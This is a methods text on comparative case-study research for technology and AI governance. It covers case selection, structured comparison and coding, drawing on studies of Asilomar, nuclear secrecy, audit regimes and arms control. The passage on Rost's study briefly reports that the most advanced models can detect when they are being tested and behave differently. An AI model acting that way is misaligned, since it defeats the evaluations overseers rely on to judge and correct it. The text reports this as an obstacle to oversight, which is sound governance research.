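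Bennett and Elman set out the two rules that put this principle into practice. Under the rule of inclusion, a case is relevant if at least one condition in the theory predicts the outcome. Under the rule of exclusion, the researcher drops a case if some condition is at a level that earlier studies have shown to make the outcome impossible. When the rules conflict, exclusion wins. If the theory is that danger or the threat of regulation leads researchers to govern themselves, the rules might sort three candidates like this:

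| Candidate | Does a condition predict self-governance? | Did anything make it impossible? | Relevant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Umbrella makers | No | No | No |
| Scientists in the Soviet biological weapons programme | Yes, the danger was obvious | Yes, the state ran the programme in secret | No |
| American academic cryptographers in the 1970s | Yes, the government was already interfering | No | Yes |

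The cryptographers are a negative case because they agreed on a review system with a government agency instead of setting up their own. Leaving out harmless trades such as umbrella making is important because a data set with a thousand of them, none of which governed itself, would make danger look like an excellent predictor of self-governance.

The rule of exclusion is open to abuse. It relies on earlier studies to establish what is impossible, and there are few such studies of technology governance, so a researcher could dismiss an awkward failure as a case where success was impossible. Researchers should therefore record the reason for each exclusion, and that reason shouldn't come from the theory under test.

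How strongly negative cases count against a theory depends on the kind of claim the theory makes. The sociologist Theda Skocpol argued that foreign military threats help to set off social revolutions. Geddes examined nine Latin American countries that seemed to meet Skocpol's other conditions, and found seven serious military defeats with no revolution, one defeat followed by a revolution, and two revolutions without a recent defeat. Sekhon (2004) replies in *Quality Meets Quantity* that this evidence is compelling only if the claim is that threats are necessary or sufficient for revolution. Threats could still make revolution more likely, since one revolution after eight defeats could be a higher rate than two in all the years without a recent defeat.

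Negative cases are useful even when they have no close match among the positive ones. Mikkelsen suggests examining them for "failure mechanisms", the processes that prevent a possible outcome, and checking that the supposed cause of success was not also at work there. One of Mikkelsen's examples is Nina Tannenwald's study of the taboo against using nuclear weapons, in which Hiroshima and Nagasaki are the negative case. Some people protested against using the bomb on Japan, but moral arguments were less prominent than in later decisions not to use it. If they had been just as prominent in 1945, that would cast doubt on the taboo as an explanation for the later decisions.

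### When selecting on the outcome is sound

Bennett and Elman argue that critics often object to studying only successes when the objection doesn't apply. If the claim is that a condition is necessary, successes are the cases to examine, since only a success without the condition can refute it. For example, the physicists of 1939 governed themselves without a threat of regulation, which refutes the claim that self-governance needs one. But successes alone can't show that a necessary condition is important, since failed cases may have met it too, as with arms treaties, where both the successful and the failed efforts had negotiators.

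Bennett and Elman also defend choosing cases by outcome when the researcher uses process tracing, which means looking inside a case for evidence of each step between cause and outcome. The conclusion then rests on that evidence, such as a letter or the minutes of a meeting, rather than on a comparison with other cases. Geddes agrees that cases chosen by outcome are "ideal for digging into the details of how phenomena come about", but denies that they can test the theories they suggest. Geddes and the other two disagree over whether evidence from inside one case can count as a test. Someone advising a government has a further reason to include failed cases. Knowing that support from journals helped at Asilomar is useful, but the government also needs to know how often such support has achieved nothing.

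### Loke's selection, step by step

Loke's study is a good example of selection because it is open about nearly every choice. Loke worked on it during a summer fellowship at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, and wanted to know whether AI developers might govern themselves. Internet searches, the literature on self-governance and colleagues' suggestions produced 20 leads. Loke spent one to two hours on each and scored it 1, 3 or 5 on three criteria that seemed important features of AI development: whether private actors led the effort, whether it involved technology, and whether it addressed harm to third parties. The first two criteria had a weight of 2 and harm had a weight of 1, so the overall score was:

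(2 × private + 2 × technology + harm) ÷ 5

The weights can change how cases rank. For example, a private technology effort with little at stake for outsiders might score 5, 5 and 1, while a partly private effort against a grave danger might score 3, 3 and 5. Under Loke's weights the first ranks higher, by 4.2 to 3.4, but with equal weights they would tie.

Loke calls the ratings "uncertain and highly subjective", and used both the scores and intuition to decide that seven cases were somewhat similar to AI. One was the creation of the Air Commerce Act, an American aviation law that Congress passed in 1926, though Loke dates it to 1962. Loke dropped this case for lack of information, which left six. Loke also dropped two criteria for the same reason: whether the actors had conflicting interests, and whether the risks were complex and uncertain. Both seem important for AI, where companies compete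 and experts disagree about the dangers. Because Loke reports these omissions, another researcher can spend longer on each case and restore the criteria.

The six cases are the physicists, Asilomar, the biology journals, the synthetic biologists, the DNA manufacturers and an effort in nanotechnology. Four are from biotechnology, so a habit specific to biologists could be mistaken for a general rule. Loke is rightly cautious about generalising.

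Loke reasonably chose cases for their similarity to AI, but chose only from efforts at self-governance. Loke asks what makes such efforts more likely to occur, but one occurred in all six cases, so the outcomes vary only in how well the efforts went. The physicists and Asilomar did best, the journals had low to moderate success, and the efforts in synthetic biology and nanotechnology failed. Loke's finding that self-governance is more likely to occur when the risks are salient therefore rests on evidence that existing efforts tend to succeed when the risks are salient.

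A different universe of cases would have fixed this with little extra work. Loke could have listed occasions on which private researchers or companies learned that their technology might seriously harm outsiders, scored each for its similarity to AI, and only then looked up whether anyone tried to organise a response. The list would have included fields where people saw the danger and did nothing. Those cases are harder to find because fewer people write histories of them.

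## Asking the same questions of every case

After choosing the cases, the researcher writes one list of questions and answers every question for every case. This is the core of structured, focused comparison, which George set out in *Case Studies and Theory Development* (1979), published in a volume on the study of diplomacy. George and Bennett later expanded it into step-by-step advice.

They present the method as a remedy for a fault in earlier work. After the Second World War, political scientists wrote many single case studies of foreign policy. Each author followed personal interests and used whatever records were available, so readers could learn from each study but could not combine their findings. In 1968 the political scientist James Rosenau complained that the findings did not accumulate.

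"Structured" means that the researcher asks the same general questions of each case. "Focused" means that the researcher looks only at the aspects of a case that bear on a stated objective and theory. Researchers need the theory to explain the facts they collect, and they need the standard questions to keep them from looking for different evidence in each case until the theory seems to fit. George and Bennett apply both requirements even to a study of one case, because someone may want to add others later.

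### From a theory to a list of questions

George and Bennett divide study design into five tasks: setting the objective, specifying the variables, selecting the cases, deciding how to describe variation in each variable, and writing the questions. In the study of near misses, the research question already sets the objective and the main variables, and the researcher has chosen the cases, so the last two tasks remain.

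The fourth task, choosing categories for how the cases vary, is easy to neglect. In an earlier study of deterrence, Alexander George and Richard Smoke found that sorting outcomes into successes and failures was too crude, because there were several types of failure, each with its own explanation. Protection for staff may also vary by type, since a manager's promise, a union agreement and a statute might not reassure people equally. Recording only whether staff were protected would hide these differences. But if a study of six industries uses too many categories, each will contain a single case. George and Bennett recommend settling the categories after a first look at how the cases vary.

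"Was oversight strong?" is a bad question because it doesn't specify what counts as strength. A researcher who knows that an accident happened will tend to answer no, and the study will then appear to show that weak oversight goes with accidents. A better question is "Could inspectors enter without notice, and did they ever do so?" A researcher should be able to answer the first half from a statute and the second from an inspection log, whatever happened afterwards. Asking both also distinguishes powers that exist only on paper from those that inspectors use.

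Even this question is useful only for testing the theory that surprise visits catch violations a firm would otherwise hide. If the theory were that inspectors fail because they don't understand the technology, it would be more useful to ask how many of them had worked in the industry. One way to derive questions from a theory is to split it into steps and consider what document each step would have left behind.

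| Step in the theory | Question for every industry | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Staff report because they do not expect punishment | Did a written rule forbid punishing people who reported near misses, and did anyone suffer punishment anyway? | Statutes, union agreements, disciplinary records |
| Analysts see that the same thing has happened elsewhere | Did one office receive reports from several companies? | The office's founding rules and annual reports |
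| Someone with authority orders a correction | Could the regulator order a correction without the company's consent, and did it ever do so? | Statutes, published orders |
| The hazard becomes rarer | How long after the first record of a hazard did companies correct it? | Reports, accident inquiries, maintenance records |

The last question needs care, because an industry without a reporting system may have no record of when someone first noticed a hazard. The researcher could date every hazard from the first accident inquiry that mentions it. This would treat all the industries alike, but it would miss any hazard that was removed because of a report before it caused an accident. The list also needs questions about rival explanations, such as whether new equipment or pressure from insurers led to the hazard's removal. Every question must make sense for every case, which rules out "Did pilots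 trust the system?" because it applies only to aviation.

### Six questions put to six arrangements

Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, applied the method to AI governance itself. Rost asked the same six questions about six governance arrangements and rated each answer strong, adequate, strained or failing. The arrangements are ordered by how far the AI's abilities exceed those of its overseers, and they range from software that American courts use in sentencing to estimate a defendant's risk of reoffending to the voluntary safety commitments of the leading AI companies. Rost included the IAEA's nuclear safeguards, which don't govern AI, because people often propose them as a model.

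| Question, in short | Sentencing software | FDA rules on medical AI | EU AI Act | IAEA safeguards | UK AI Security Institute | Voluntary commitments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy: does it justify its decisions in terms that those affected could accept? | Strained | Adequate | Strained | Adequate | Strained | Failing |
| Accountability: can an independent body get information, demand reasons and impose consequences? | Strained | Strong | Strained | Strong | Adequate | Failing |
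| Corrigibility: can outsiders correct or halt the AI system? | Adequate | Strong | Adequate | Strained | Failing | Strained |
| Non-domination: can the people affected contest decisions? | Strained | Adequate | Strained | Strained | Strained | Failing |
| Subsidiarity: does authority sit at the level where it works best? | Adequate | Adequate | Adequate | Strong | Adequate | Strained |
| Resilience: would it keep working under stress? | Adequate | Strained | Adequate | Adequate | Strained | Failing |

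Rost considered four other cases and gave a reason for excluding each. Assessing China's rules would have required reading Chinese, financial regulation overlapped with the case of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the EU's data protection law was not specific enough to AI, and self-driving vehicles had no comprehensive regime to assess.

The rating for the FDA's accountability shows how the procedure works. The agency gets information by reviewing each device before sale and from a database of adverse events. Advisory committees and congressional hearings are places to demand reasons, and the agency can recall products. Rost therefore rates accountability strong, but notes that a second analyst might choose "adequate" because the FDA depends largely on manufacturers' reports after a device goes on sale. Readers who disagree with the rating can see which fact to dispute. The legitimacy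 question is harder to settle this way, since no document records what the people affected could reasonably accept.

Rost concludes that legitimacy and non-domination come under strain more consistently than corrigibility and resilience, but the evidence for this is thin. Among the five arrangements other than the IAEA, legitimacy and non-domination are strained or failing in four, resilience in three and corrigibility in two. Rost regards the "adequate" rating for the EU AI Act's resilience as borderline, because most of the bodies it relies on have not yet been tested. If a second analyst changed that one rating to "strained", resilience would be strained or failing in as many arrangements as legitimacy. One person devised the framework and assigned all 36 ratings, and Rost calls independent raters the most important next step.

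Governance also seems to weaken as the gap between AI's capabilities and its overseers' widens, but Rost admits that the sample can't establish this, because the most capable systems also have the weakest institutions. From the smallest gap to the largest, and again without the IAEA, the cases have 3, 1, 3, 4 and 6 strained or failing ratings. Ordering the cases by the maturity of their institutions would fit these numbers about as well. Most of the apparent trend also comes from the voluntary commitments, and without them the numbers are 3, 1, 3 and 4. Those commitments are voluntary because the companies designed them that way, which may have nothing to do with how capable the models are.

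To separate the effects of capability and weak institutions, a researcher would need cases that have one without the other, such as a highly capable model under a regulator with the legal power to halt it, or simple software governed only by its maker's promises. The sentencing software, a simple statistical tool under fragmented oversight, comes close to the second, and it has as many strained ratings as the AI Act. So weak institutions can apparently produce strain on their own, though this doesn't rule out a further effect from capability. Rost suggests looking for the missing variation in China, finance and self-driving vehicles, all of which the study excluded.

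### Nine audit regimes

In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) compared nine audit regimes, eight American and one European, to examine whether governments or private firms should audit advanced AI. The regimes cover aircraft certification, medical software, company accounts, credit ratings, radio devices, large online platforms, and cybersecurity at nuclear plants, power grids and defence contractors. For each regime, they asked who develops the audit, who collects the evidence and who judges it.

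Stein and colleagues also rated each industry high, medium or low on seven conditions that might explain the answers. They used a measurable proxy for each condition, such as an auditor's typical salary for how specialised the skills are. Four of the conditions make up what they call criticality: the potential harm to outsiders, uncertainty about the risks, the cost of checking a firm's claims, and the sensitivity of the information. Public bodies did more of the auditing where criticality was high, as in aviation and nuclear cybersecurity, while private auditors did most of it for radio devices. Stein and colleagues recommend that governments take a direct part in the most sensitive tests of AI models and leave more routine audits to private firms under public supervision.

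In making that recommendation, Stein and colleagues assume that a regime works well when its auditors suit the conditions of the industry. Their comparison records who audits, but not whether the audits work. By contrast, Judge, Nitzberg and Russell (2025) state in *When code isn't law* that oversight by an expert agency has succeeded in aviation and nuclear power. The nine-regime study includes cases from both sectors but can't test this claim, because it has no question about accidents or any other result.

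Numerical stand-ins make answers easier to check, and some of these answers don't hold up. As a stand-in for the harm medical software might do, Stein and colleagues used the UK National Risk Register's entry for accidents involving dangerous goods, which has little to do with medical software. The register gives these accidents a limited impact and a likelihood of 1 to 5 percent. That is low by the paper's own cut-offs, but the paper lists it as high. The paper counts high as 3, medium as 2 and low as 1, so correcting this entry lowers the average criticality of medical software from 2.25 to 1.75. Radio devices also score 1.75, so an industry the government audits heavily would be no more critical than one it leaves mostly to private auditors.

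### Structured in name only

An author may list questions near the start of a paper without using them. The simplest check is to look for cases that appear in the methods but not in the results. Stein and colleagues estimated how many auditing staff a government would need for AI by scaling up the staff of other regulators. For aviation, they divided 1,822 staff by the industry's revenue of $63 billion and multiplied by the AI industry's $25 billion, which gives about 720. They concluded that a country like the United States might need hundreds of auditing staff.

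Their main table of staff numbers covers only seven of the nine regimes. They left out defence contractors because they had no figures for Defense Department staff, and online platforms because that case is European. Their appendix does list 50 planned staff for platforms, an industry worth 14 billion, which scales to about 90 staff. That is slightly below their range for medical devices and far below aviation, although the public regulator takes part in every step of auditing the platforms. Including platforms would have weakened the link between public involvement and staff numbers.

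Researchers may also change the questions midway. Improving a question is fine, but if the researcher studying near misses notices in the fourth industry that anonymity matters, they need to ask about it in the first three too. George and Bennett advise researchers to redo case studies if necessary and to tell readers how their expectations and data collection rules changed.

A question can also change its meaning while its wording stays the same. Rost rates the UK AI Security Institute as failing on corrigibility because the institute can't make a company change or withhold a model. No outside body can do so under the voluntary commitments either, but Rost rates these as only strained because companies can correct their own models. The two arrangements involve many of the same companies, so this ability should count in both cases or neither. Rost concedes that a reviewer could reasonably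 rate the voluntary commitments as failing.

Conclusions can also rest on facts that the questions never covered. Rost's other main finding is that the kind of obstacle to oversight changes as AI becomes more capable. Trade secrecy hides how the sentencing software works, and disclosure would fix that, but it would not be enough for the most advanced models, which can detect that someone is testing them and behave differently. This finding may well be right, but none of the six questions deals with it. Rost illustrates each of six kinds of obstacle mainly with one case, so readers can't tell how many kinds each arrangement faces. A seventh question would help: "If the overseer received every document it asked for, could it then judge the system?"

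These faults are harder to avoid when different people write the case studies. George and Bennett contrast two such projects. For a 1966 book on political opposition in Western democracies, Robert Dahl recruited eminent specialists who each took their own approach, and he had to draw their differing findings together in the final chapters. Michael Krepon and Dan Caldwell, who edited a book on how the US Senate handled arms control treaties, gave their authors common guidelines, checked the work as it progressed and intervened when someone departed from the guidelines.

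## Working from historical sources, and what historians object to

A primary source comes from the people and time under study, such as meeting minutes, a diplomatic cable or an eyewitness's recollections. A secondary source is a later account that a historian or another researcher writes from such material. Researchers who compare four or five technologies work mostly from secondary sources, so their answers depend on choices that historians have already made.

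In *IR in the Archive*, a guide to sources for scholars of international relations, Mulich (2021) sees nothing inherently wrong with this. A project may cover too much ground for one person to research in archives, or need languages the researcher can't read. Lack of time is often reason enough. Darnton (2018), in *Archives and Inference*, reports that the two largest series of President Franklin Roosevelt's papers hold about 3.5 million pages, and that the library had digitised neither at the time. Other archives are closed. After the Second World War, American law made whole categories of nuclear information secret by default, and officials released it only after review.

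Each retelling can introduce errors. Peterson (2010), in the teaching case *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research*, quotes the microbiologist Norman Zinder on how little many early researchers knew about avoiding infection. Zinder said this to an interviewer, Charles Weiner, in September 1975, and Peterson took it from a 1982 book by Sheldon Krimsky, so anyone who quotes Peterson has it third-hand. Peterson also gives one graduate student two different first names. Dates differ between accounts too. Grace places an earlier conference on laboratory hazards about a year and a half before the famous one of February 1975, while Peterson places it in January 1973, so a researcher measuring how fast the biologists responded could be off by seven months.

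### Choosing among historians

Relying on the wrong historian can distort a case study more than getting a date wrong. Lustick (1996), in *History, Historiography, and Political Science*, points out that historians' accounts of the same events differ in substance and in the implicit theories that determine what each historian treats as important. Social scientists tend to prefer accounts that match their expectations, so the data they take from those accounts support the theory they started with.

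The dispute over why the Baruch Plan failed shows how a researcher's theory could bias their choice of sources. A researcher who suspects that treaties fail when their terms are unfair will prefer the account in which the plan failed because the Soviets feared American dominance to the one in which it failed because of Cold War tension. They will then record the terms as unfair and count the case as confirming their theory. Checking the facts wouldn't expose the problem, because every fact in both accounts might be true.

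Lustick's remedy is to study the pattern of historians' accounts as well as the events, and to tell the reader which historians disagree with each other. Lustick adds that this can give a small study more observations than variables. But if several historians used the same files or relied on one another, their accounts provide little more evidence than a single account would.

Others have turned Lustick's argument into rules. Møller (2020), in *Feet of Clay?*, offers four quick checks that a reader can make without knowing the period:

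- Does the author rely mainly on historians, and not on other social scientists?
- Is most of the historical work fairly recent?
- Does the author acknowledge that historians disagree, and try to judge between them?
- Do specific claims come with page numbers?

Møller applied these to a 2015 article about medieval Europe, which argued that rulers' political power was bundled with property rights in a kind of "shareholder state". The article cited six authorities for this, of whom only one was a general historian and one a legal historian. Their books dated from 1975 and 1983, and the article gave no page numbers. Møller advises journal editors against simply asking a historian to review such work, since most historians would object to any generalising and might also favour their own school of thought.

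In Broadstreet's *The Problem of History Revisited*, Møller adds that the researcher and the historian must mean the same thing by a term. Historians once described ancient China as feudal, then decided that it was not, then gave up the word even for Europe, and later accepted it again for Europe if carefully defined. A dataset that records China as feudal therefore relies on a view that historians later dropped. "Self-regulation" could cause similar trouble in AI governance, because one author may use it for any rule that scientists write and another only for rules that no government enforces. Møller and Skaaning (2021), in *The Ulysses Principle*, recommend that researchers commit in advance to rules like this one. Møller admits to finding the rules hard to follow, perhaps because the profession rewards clear findings more than admitting doubt.

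### Checking pivotal claims in the archives

Comparing several histories doesn't help if they all rely on the same original source. Møller warns in *The Problem of History* (2022) that much of what people believe about the past rests on a single source from the time, often a biased one, or on stories written down long afterwards. Most researchers can't check everything against the original documents, but they can check the claims that, if false, would change their conclusion.

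Darnton studied a debate over whether Roosevelt deliberately provoked Japan and Germany in the months before the attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941. Three political scientists had published on the question, and both sides cited documents. But the historian Robert Dallek cites more primary sources in one chapter than the three do in all the works Darnton examined. Dallek's sources include unpublished government-commissioned opinion polls, which bear directly on whether public opinion held Roosevelt back. None of the three had used these polls, although they were available online.

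Citing more documents doesn't solve the problem by itself. The historian Charles Beard drew on the best collection of documents available in the 1940s to argue that Roosevelt had manoeuvred the country into war. Another historian, Samuel Eliot Morison, complained that Beard had misquoted little but picked the evidence to fit his thesis. Darnton therefore asks researchers to say which boxes and folders they searched and why, including those where they found nothing useful. In the near-miss study, a researcher who quotes three inspection reports should say how many years of reports they read to find them.

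Darnton warns that search terms affect the result, since searching for crises will turn up crises and searching for peace overtures will turn up those. The same applies to questions put to a language model. "Find evidence that Asilomar averted regulation" is likely to produce a one-sided answer, so it is better to ask for the main accounts on each side and historians' criticisms of each.

Language models can read many more books than a researcher has time for, in many more languages, which weakens two of the reasons for relying on a few secondary sources. But they can't give access to closed archives or read papers that nobody has digitised. They can also make up references, or attribute to a real book a claim that it doesn't contain. Searching for the book is usually enough to expose a made-up reference, but a wrong summary of a real book is harder to catch. Møller's rule about page numbers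 helps with this, and the researcher should get the page number, open the book and read the passage.

### Grace's check of the Asilomar story

Grace's study of the Asilomar conference is a good example of checking a familiar story before using it. Alexander Berger of GiveWell, a charity evaluator, had described six features that make preparing for AI risk look unpromising:

- the danger is new
- few eminent scientists worry about it
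- predicting it takes complex reasoning
- the remedies are useless if the danger isn't real
- there is little feedback on whether they work
- people must act fifteen years or more in advance

If the biologists had succeeded despite all six, that would be encouraging for AI.

Grace used records and writings from the time, histories such as Krimsky's, and four interviews, which MIRI published. Two were with David Baltimore and Paul Berg, who helped organise the conference. The third was with the geneticist George Church, who did not attend, and the fourth was with Berger, about early responses to future risks in general.

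Much of the familiar story held up. Scientists observed the moratorium even though some disagreed with it. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which provided most of the funding, required its grantees to follow guidelines based on the conference's recommendations, and companies followed them voluntarily. The danger was fairly new and hard to assess, as it is with AI.

The comparison between Asilomar and AI is weak mainly on the question of early action. Baltimore recalled that participants spent little time on dangers more than five years away, and he knew of nobody who had foreseen the methods that suddenly made recombinant DNA easy to produce. Asilomar therefore provides little evidence about whether people can prepare for a danger decades ahead. It also had more support from eminent scientists than work on AI risk had in 2015.

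Grace also found that the decisions were less open than the story suggests. The organisers did not expect consensus and planned to issue their recommendations without a vote. Participants insisted on voting and overwhelmingly approved the text. The organisers then edited it again, which annoyed some participants. When one working group disagreed with the recommendations, the organisers refused to publish its view at length. Scientists also tended to consider their own experiments safe and other people's risky. Robert Pollack, who had first challenged Berg over a planned experiment, admitted that he would probably have explained away the danger if the work had been his own.

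Grace calls the judgements about what made the Asilomar conference succeed subjective, and the choice of interviewees is one reason to be cautious about them. The two who attended had helped to run it and were looking back about forty years. Both largely credited its success to keeping the discussion to scientific questions, a decision the organisers had made themselves and one that Krimsky considers a fault. Grace also had a harsher complaint second-hand, that people at the conference were afraid to speak their minds. It came from a book by Henry Bourne based on the claims of Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, two pioneers of the technique. Weiner's 1975 interviews would be a good place to check this, since Weiner spoke to Zinder only about six months after the conference.

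### What the Asilomar story leaves out

Later critics have objected more to where the story begins and ends than to its facts. The historian of science Benjamin Hurlbut argues that people remember Asilomar as showing that scientists foresee a technology's dangers and the law follows, leaving the public to react only to questions that scientists have already framed. The organisers had, for example, excluded military uses and the genetic engineering of humans from the agenda. *Governance Frameworks for Biotechnologies Beyond Conventional Containment*, by an organiser of a later meeting, makes the more technical criticism that the 1975 meeting led people to equate safety with physical containment, which is little help with organisms meant for release, such as genetically modified crops.

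*Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make* (Aidinoff and Kaiser, 2024), an essay in Issues in Science and Technology, treats the conference as a small part of a longer process. In June 1976, on the evening the NIH announced its guidelines, the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home of Harvard and MIT, held a public hearing on recombinant DNA research in the city. A local review board then met twice a week through the autumn, knowing that the city might ban the research completely if the board couldn't agree on rules. In February 1977 Cambridge passed an ordinance that went beyond the federal guidelines. Residents had called for a biohazards committee and regular laboratory inspections. Civic groups in at least six other American cities also worked out local rules.

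Grace mentions Cambridge in one sentence, as an exception to the lack of further regulation. Neither account is wrong, but a researcher would record different outcomes from them. If the case is the conference, the biologists largely escaped regulation, but if it is the governance of recombinant DNA from 1973 to 1977, scientists wrote the first rules and some local governments then imposed stricter ones. This is the problem Lustick described, and it is also why a researcher should fix the boundaries of a case before reading about it.

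The two accounts also disagree factually. Grace writes that the conference ended the moratorium, while Aidinoff and Kaiser write that the conference recommended extending it. Both may be partly right, because the recommendations allowed most research to go ahead under safeguards but asked scientists to defer the most dangerous experiments. Anyone who wants to cite Asilomar as a precedent for pausing AI research should read the conference's own statement first.

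### Whether the past can teach lessons at all

In 2016 the political scientist Graham Allison and the historian Niall Ferguson published a manifesto for "applied history", which starts from a present problem and looks for precedents that might help with it. They wanted the US president to appoint a council of historical advisers. They built on the work of Richard Neustadt and Ernest May, who had taught officials to list similarities and differences before trusting an analogy. Many historians are uneasy about this kind of work.

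Some historians object that events depend too much on their context. A writer in War on the Rocks reports that some diplomatic historians think it impossible to identify an independent variable, since every variable depends on others. Taken strictly, this objection would rule out all lessons from history and most of what historians write. Krimsky, for instance, argues that the political climate of the years before Asilomar, when scientists were under attack for their part in the Vietnam War, probably influenced how biologists behaved in the controversy over recombinant DNA. This causal claim relies on a general idea of how people behave.

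A milder version of the objection is sound. If Krimsky is right, the moratorium was partly a result of campus politics around 1970, and a lesson for AI companies that leaves this out is careless. The remedy, as with a borrowed mechanism, is to state which parts of the setting mattered and check whether they are present today.

Historians also object to reading the past through present concerns. *Reading History Forward* describes the error as letting knowledge of the outcome lead to a one-sided choice of evidence. That is different from letting the present suggest the question. Unpopular Front's *History—What Is It Good For?* recounts how James Sweet, then president of the American Historical Association, criticised viewing the past through today's politics. But a feminist historian writing for History News Network points out that present concerns have also widened what historians study.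 After universities admitted more women, African Americans and Jews, scholars began to ask why the standard histories had left such groups out. A researcher who asks about near misses because of AI may similarly find records that nobody has used. The research becomes biased if they look only for records that explain the accidents they already know about.

Hindsight is harder to avoid. Mukharji and Zeckhauser (2019), in *Bound to Happen*, argue that people who know how events turned out, including professional historians, imply more certainty about causes than the evidence justifies. No method can make a researcher forget the outcome, so every lesson deserves somewhat less confidence, though this alone is no reason to reject one. Grace limits the effect of hindsight by asking separately whether the dangers of recombinant DNA were real, which they were not, and whether it was reasonable to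 fear them in 1975, which scientists still dispute.

Present assumptions can influence the choice of cases too. *An introduction to the history of AI* places AI in a history of management and control that goes back to the 1500s, and rejects the idea that it began with Alan Turing in 1950 or at a Dartmouth College workshop in 1956. Nuclear weapons and recombinant DNA seem natural comparisons to people who see AI as a sudden, dangerous invention, while someone who sees it as a way of supervising workers and citizens would be more likely to study factory automation or biometric identification. This is a reason to consider a wider range of cases, but it is not an objection to drawing lessons from history.

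The most damaging charge is that authors choose a case because they like its lesson. Aidinoff and Kaiser note that some people who call for a "Manhattan Project" for AI mean a large, coordinated effort, while others mean tight control of information. Applied history has faced similar criticism. Allison counted sixteen occasions in five centuries when a rising power challenged a ruling one, twelve of which ended in war. The political scientist Joseph Nye replied that it was unclear what counted as a case. The economics blogger Noah Smith, whom Unpopular Front also discusses, wants historical analogies to meet the same standards of evidence and testing as social science theories. That standard is fair when an author uses history to make predictions, but too strict when the author only wants ideas. In either case, the fault lies in how the author chose the evidence, and researchers can largely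 avoid it by setting selection rules before they choose cases.

### Three technologies side by side

Aidinoff and Kaiser try to avoid relying on a single story by comparing recombinant DNA with early nuclear weapons and the polygraph. They conclude that self-policing by scientists is not enough, that oversight must include people outside the research community, and that reviews must be repeated.

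In the nuclear case, physicists tried to keep fission research secret, but the Soviet physicist Igor Kurchatov noticed that an American journal was publishing fewer papers on fission and took this as confirmation that nuclear weapons were possible. After the war, the US government built a far larger system of secrecy. It strained relations with Britain and helped officials silence critics, but didn't stop the Soviet Union from building a bomb.

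The polygraph had the opposite problem. John Larson, a police officer and physiology student, began using it in 1921, before anyone had shown that it was reliable. American courts soon began to reject its results, but almost nobody regulated its use outside the courts. By 1983, employers outside the federal government were giving job applicants more than a million tests a year. Aidinoff and Kaiser see facial recognition, which police forces can buy without regulation or standards, going the same way.

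Comparing the cases shows, as no single case does, that outside oversight can't be enough by itself and that it matters whether the public can see and challenge what the overseers do. Nuclear research was strictly controlled from outside the scientific community, and the results were poor. A writer who looked only at Cambridge could easily have missed that lesson.

The essay gives weaker support for the claim that self-policing is never enough to earn public trust. Aidinoff and Kaiser don't explain how they chose the three technologies, and Larson was promoting the polygraph, not restraining it. Since recombinant DNA turned out to be fairly safe, that case also can't show that public oversight prevented any harm. Aidinoff and Kaiser credit the Cambridge rules with building the trust that helped the city become a centre of biotechnology. But Harvard and MIT were already there and might have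 attracted the industry anyway. Comparing Cambridge with university cities that passed no such rules would help separate the two explanations.

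## Coding variables and building a dataset

After reading the sources, a researcher usually wants to compare the cases in a table, with a row for each case and a column for each variable. Coding means turning the evidence about a case into a value in that table. The codebook contains the rules for coding, which should be clear enough that a second person with the same evidence would enter the same value.

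The study of near misses needs a column for whether an industry protected staff who reported them. The codebook entry might look like this:

| Part of the entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Concept: what the variable means | Staff can report a near miss without fear of punishment |
| Indicator: what a coder can observe | Written rules against punishment, and disciplinary records |
| Scale: the permitted values | 0 = no rule; 1 = a rule that employers broke; 2 = a rule that employers kept |
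| Decision rule: how to choose a value | Enter 2 only if disciplinary records survive and show no punishment for reporting |
| Evidence note: the reason for the value | The statute, the records consulted and the page numbers |
| Missing facts | Enter "unknown", never 0 |
| Disputed facts | Enter the value each account supports, and run the analysis with both |

This scale is ordinal, like Rost's grades from strong to failing. The values have an order, but the step from 0 to 1 may be larger or smaller than the step from 1 to 2. The rule on missing facts helps prevent a false correlation. Industries that keep poor records may also be slow to correct hazards. If a coder entered 0 wherever records were missing, lack of protection would appear linked to slow correction even if protection had no effect.

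### Deciding what goes in the table

Vaynman and Volpe built their dataset to find out how a weapons technology's dual-use character affects the prospects for limiting it. No accepted list of such technologies existed, so they wrote rules to make one. They included every technology that states have used as a weapon or a weapon platform since about 1760, where a platform is a vehicle or delivery system that carries weapons. They excluded components such as fuel pumps, enabling technologies such as electricity, logistics such as railways, and means of production. A railcar carrying an artillery gun still counts because it can inflict damage.

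Vaynman and Volpe applied these rules to five lists. They started from the military analyst Andrew Krepinevich's list of revolutions in warfare, which lacked some major technologies. Lists from economic research were too detailed or too civilian, and the US government's lists of critical technologies included almost every modern innovation. To check for omissions, they also listed every capability that an arms control agreement had limited between 1816 and 2010. They ended up with 24 technologies. Some changed enough over time to need separate codes for different periods, so the dataset has 29 episodes.

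Including more technologies would have made Vaynman and Volpe's theory look stronger. According to the theory, arms control is least likely for a technology that is in use everywhere and hard to tell from its civilian version. Vaynman and Volpe quickly coded twelve of the excluded technologies, and ten fitted that description, including semiconductors, electricity and the internal combustion engine. They knew of no agreement to limit any of the ten. Adding them would have raised the number of such episodes from 5 to 15, and every addition would have counted as a correct prediction. But states had little reason to limit electricity, so the lack of a treaty on it is little evidence for the theory. Semiconductors are a less clear case, because members of the Wassenaar Arrangement control exports of some of them, and Vaynman and Volpe count export regimes as arms control elsewhere in the dataset.

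### The two variables

Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military uses of a technology from civilian ones, which affects how closely inspectors have to look. A battleship is easy to tell from a cargo ship, but many military drones look just like civilian ones. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology, which affects how much else inspectors might learn in the process. Inspectors at a shipyard could learn about many other vessels, but at a nuclear plant they would learn little about the rest of a country's forces.

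The codebook, which Vaynman and Volpe published in an online appendix, has four steps:

1. Define the technology and its boundaries, noting any disagreement among analysts.
2. Date its first operational use, and divide its history into periods if it changed.
3. Code distinguishability and integration for each period.
4. Record any effort to limit it, including ideas that never reached a negotiation.

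The coder then returns to the first step to check whether a different definition would have changed the codes.

Distinguishability has four attributes: physical properties, the development process, how armed forces deploy the technology, and how fast someone could convert a civilian version into a weapon. Integration has two attributes, the range of uses and the cost of each additional unit. The coder weighs the attributes and enters an overall value of high or low. Integration gets separate values for military and civilian use, and the coder labels it "mixed" if the two values differ. Chemical technology has mixed integration because chemical weapons have few military uses but the chemical industry serves much of the economy.

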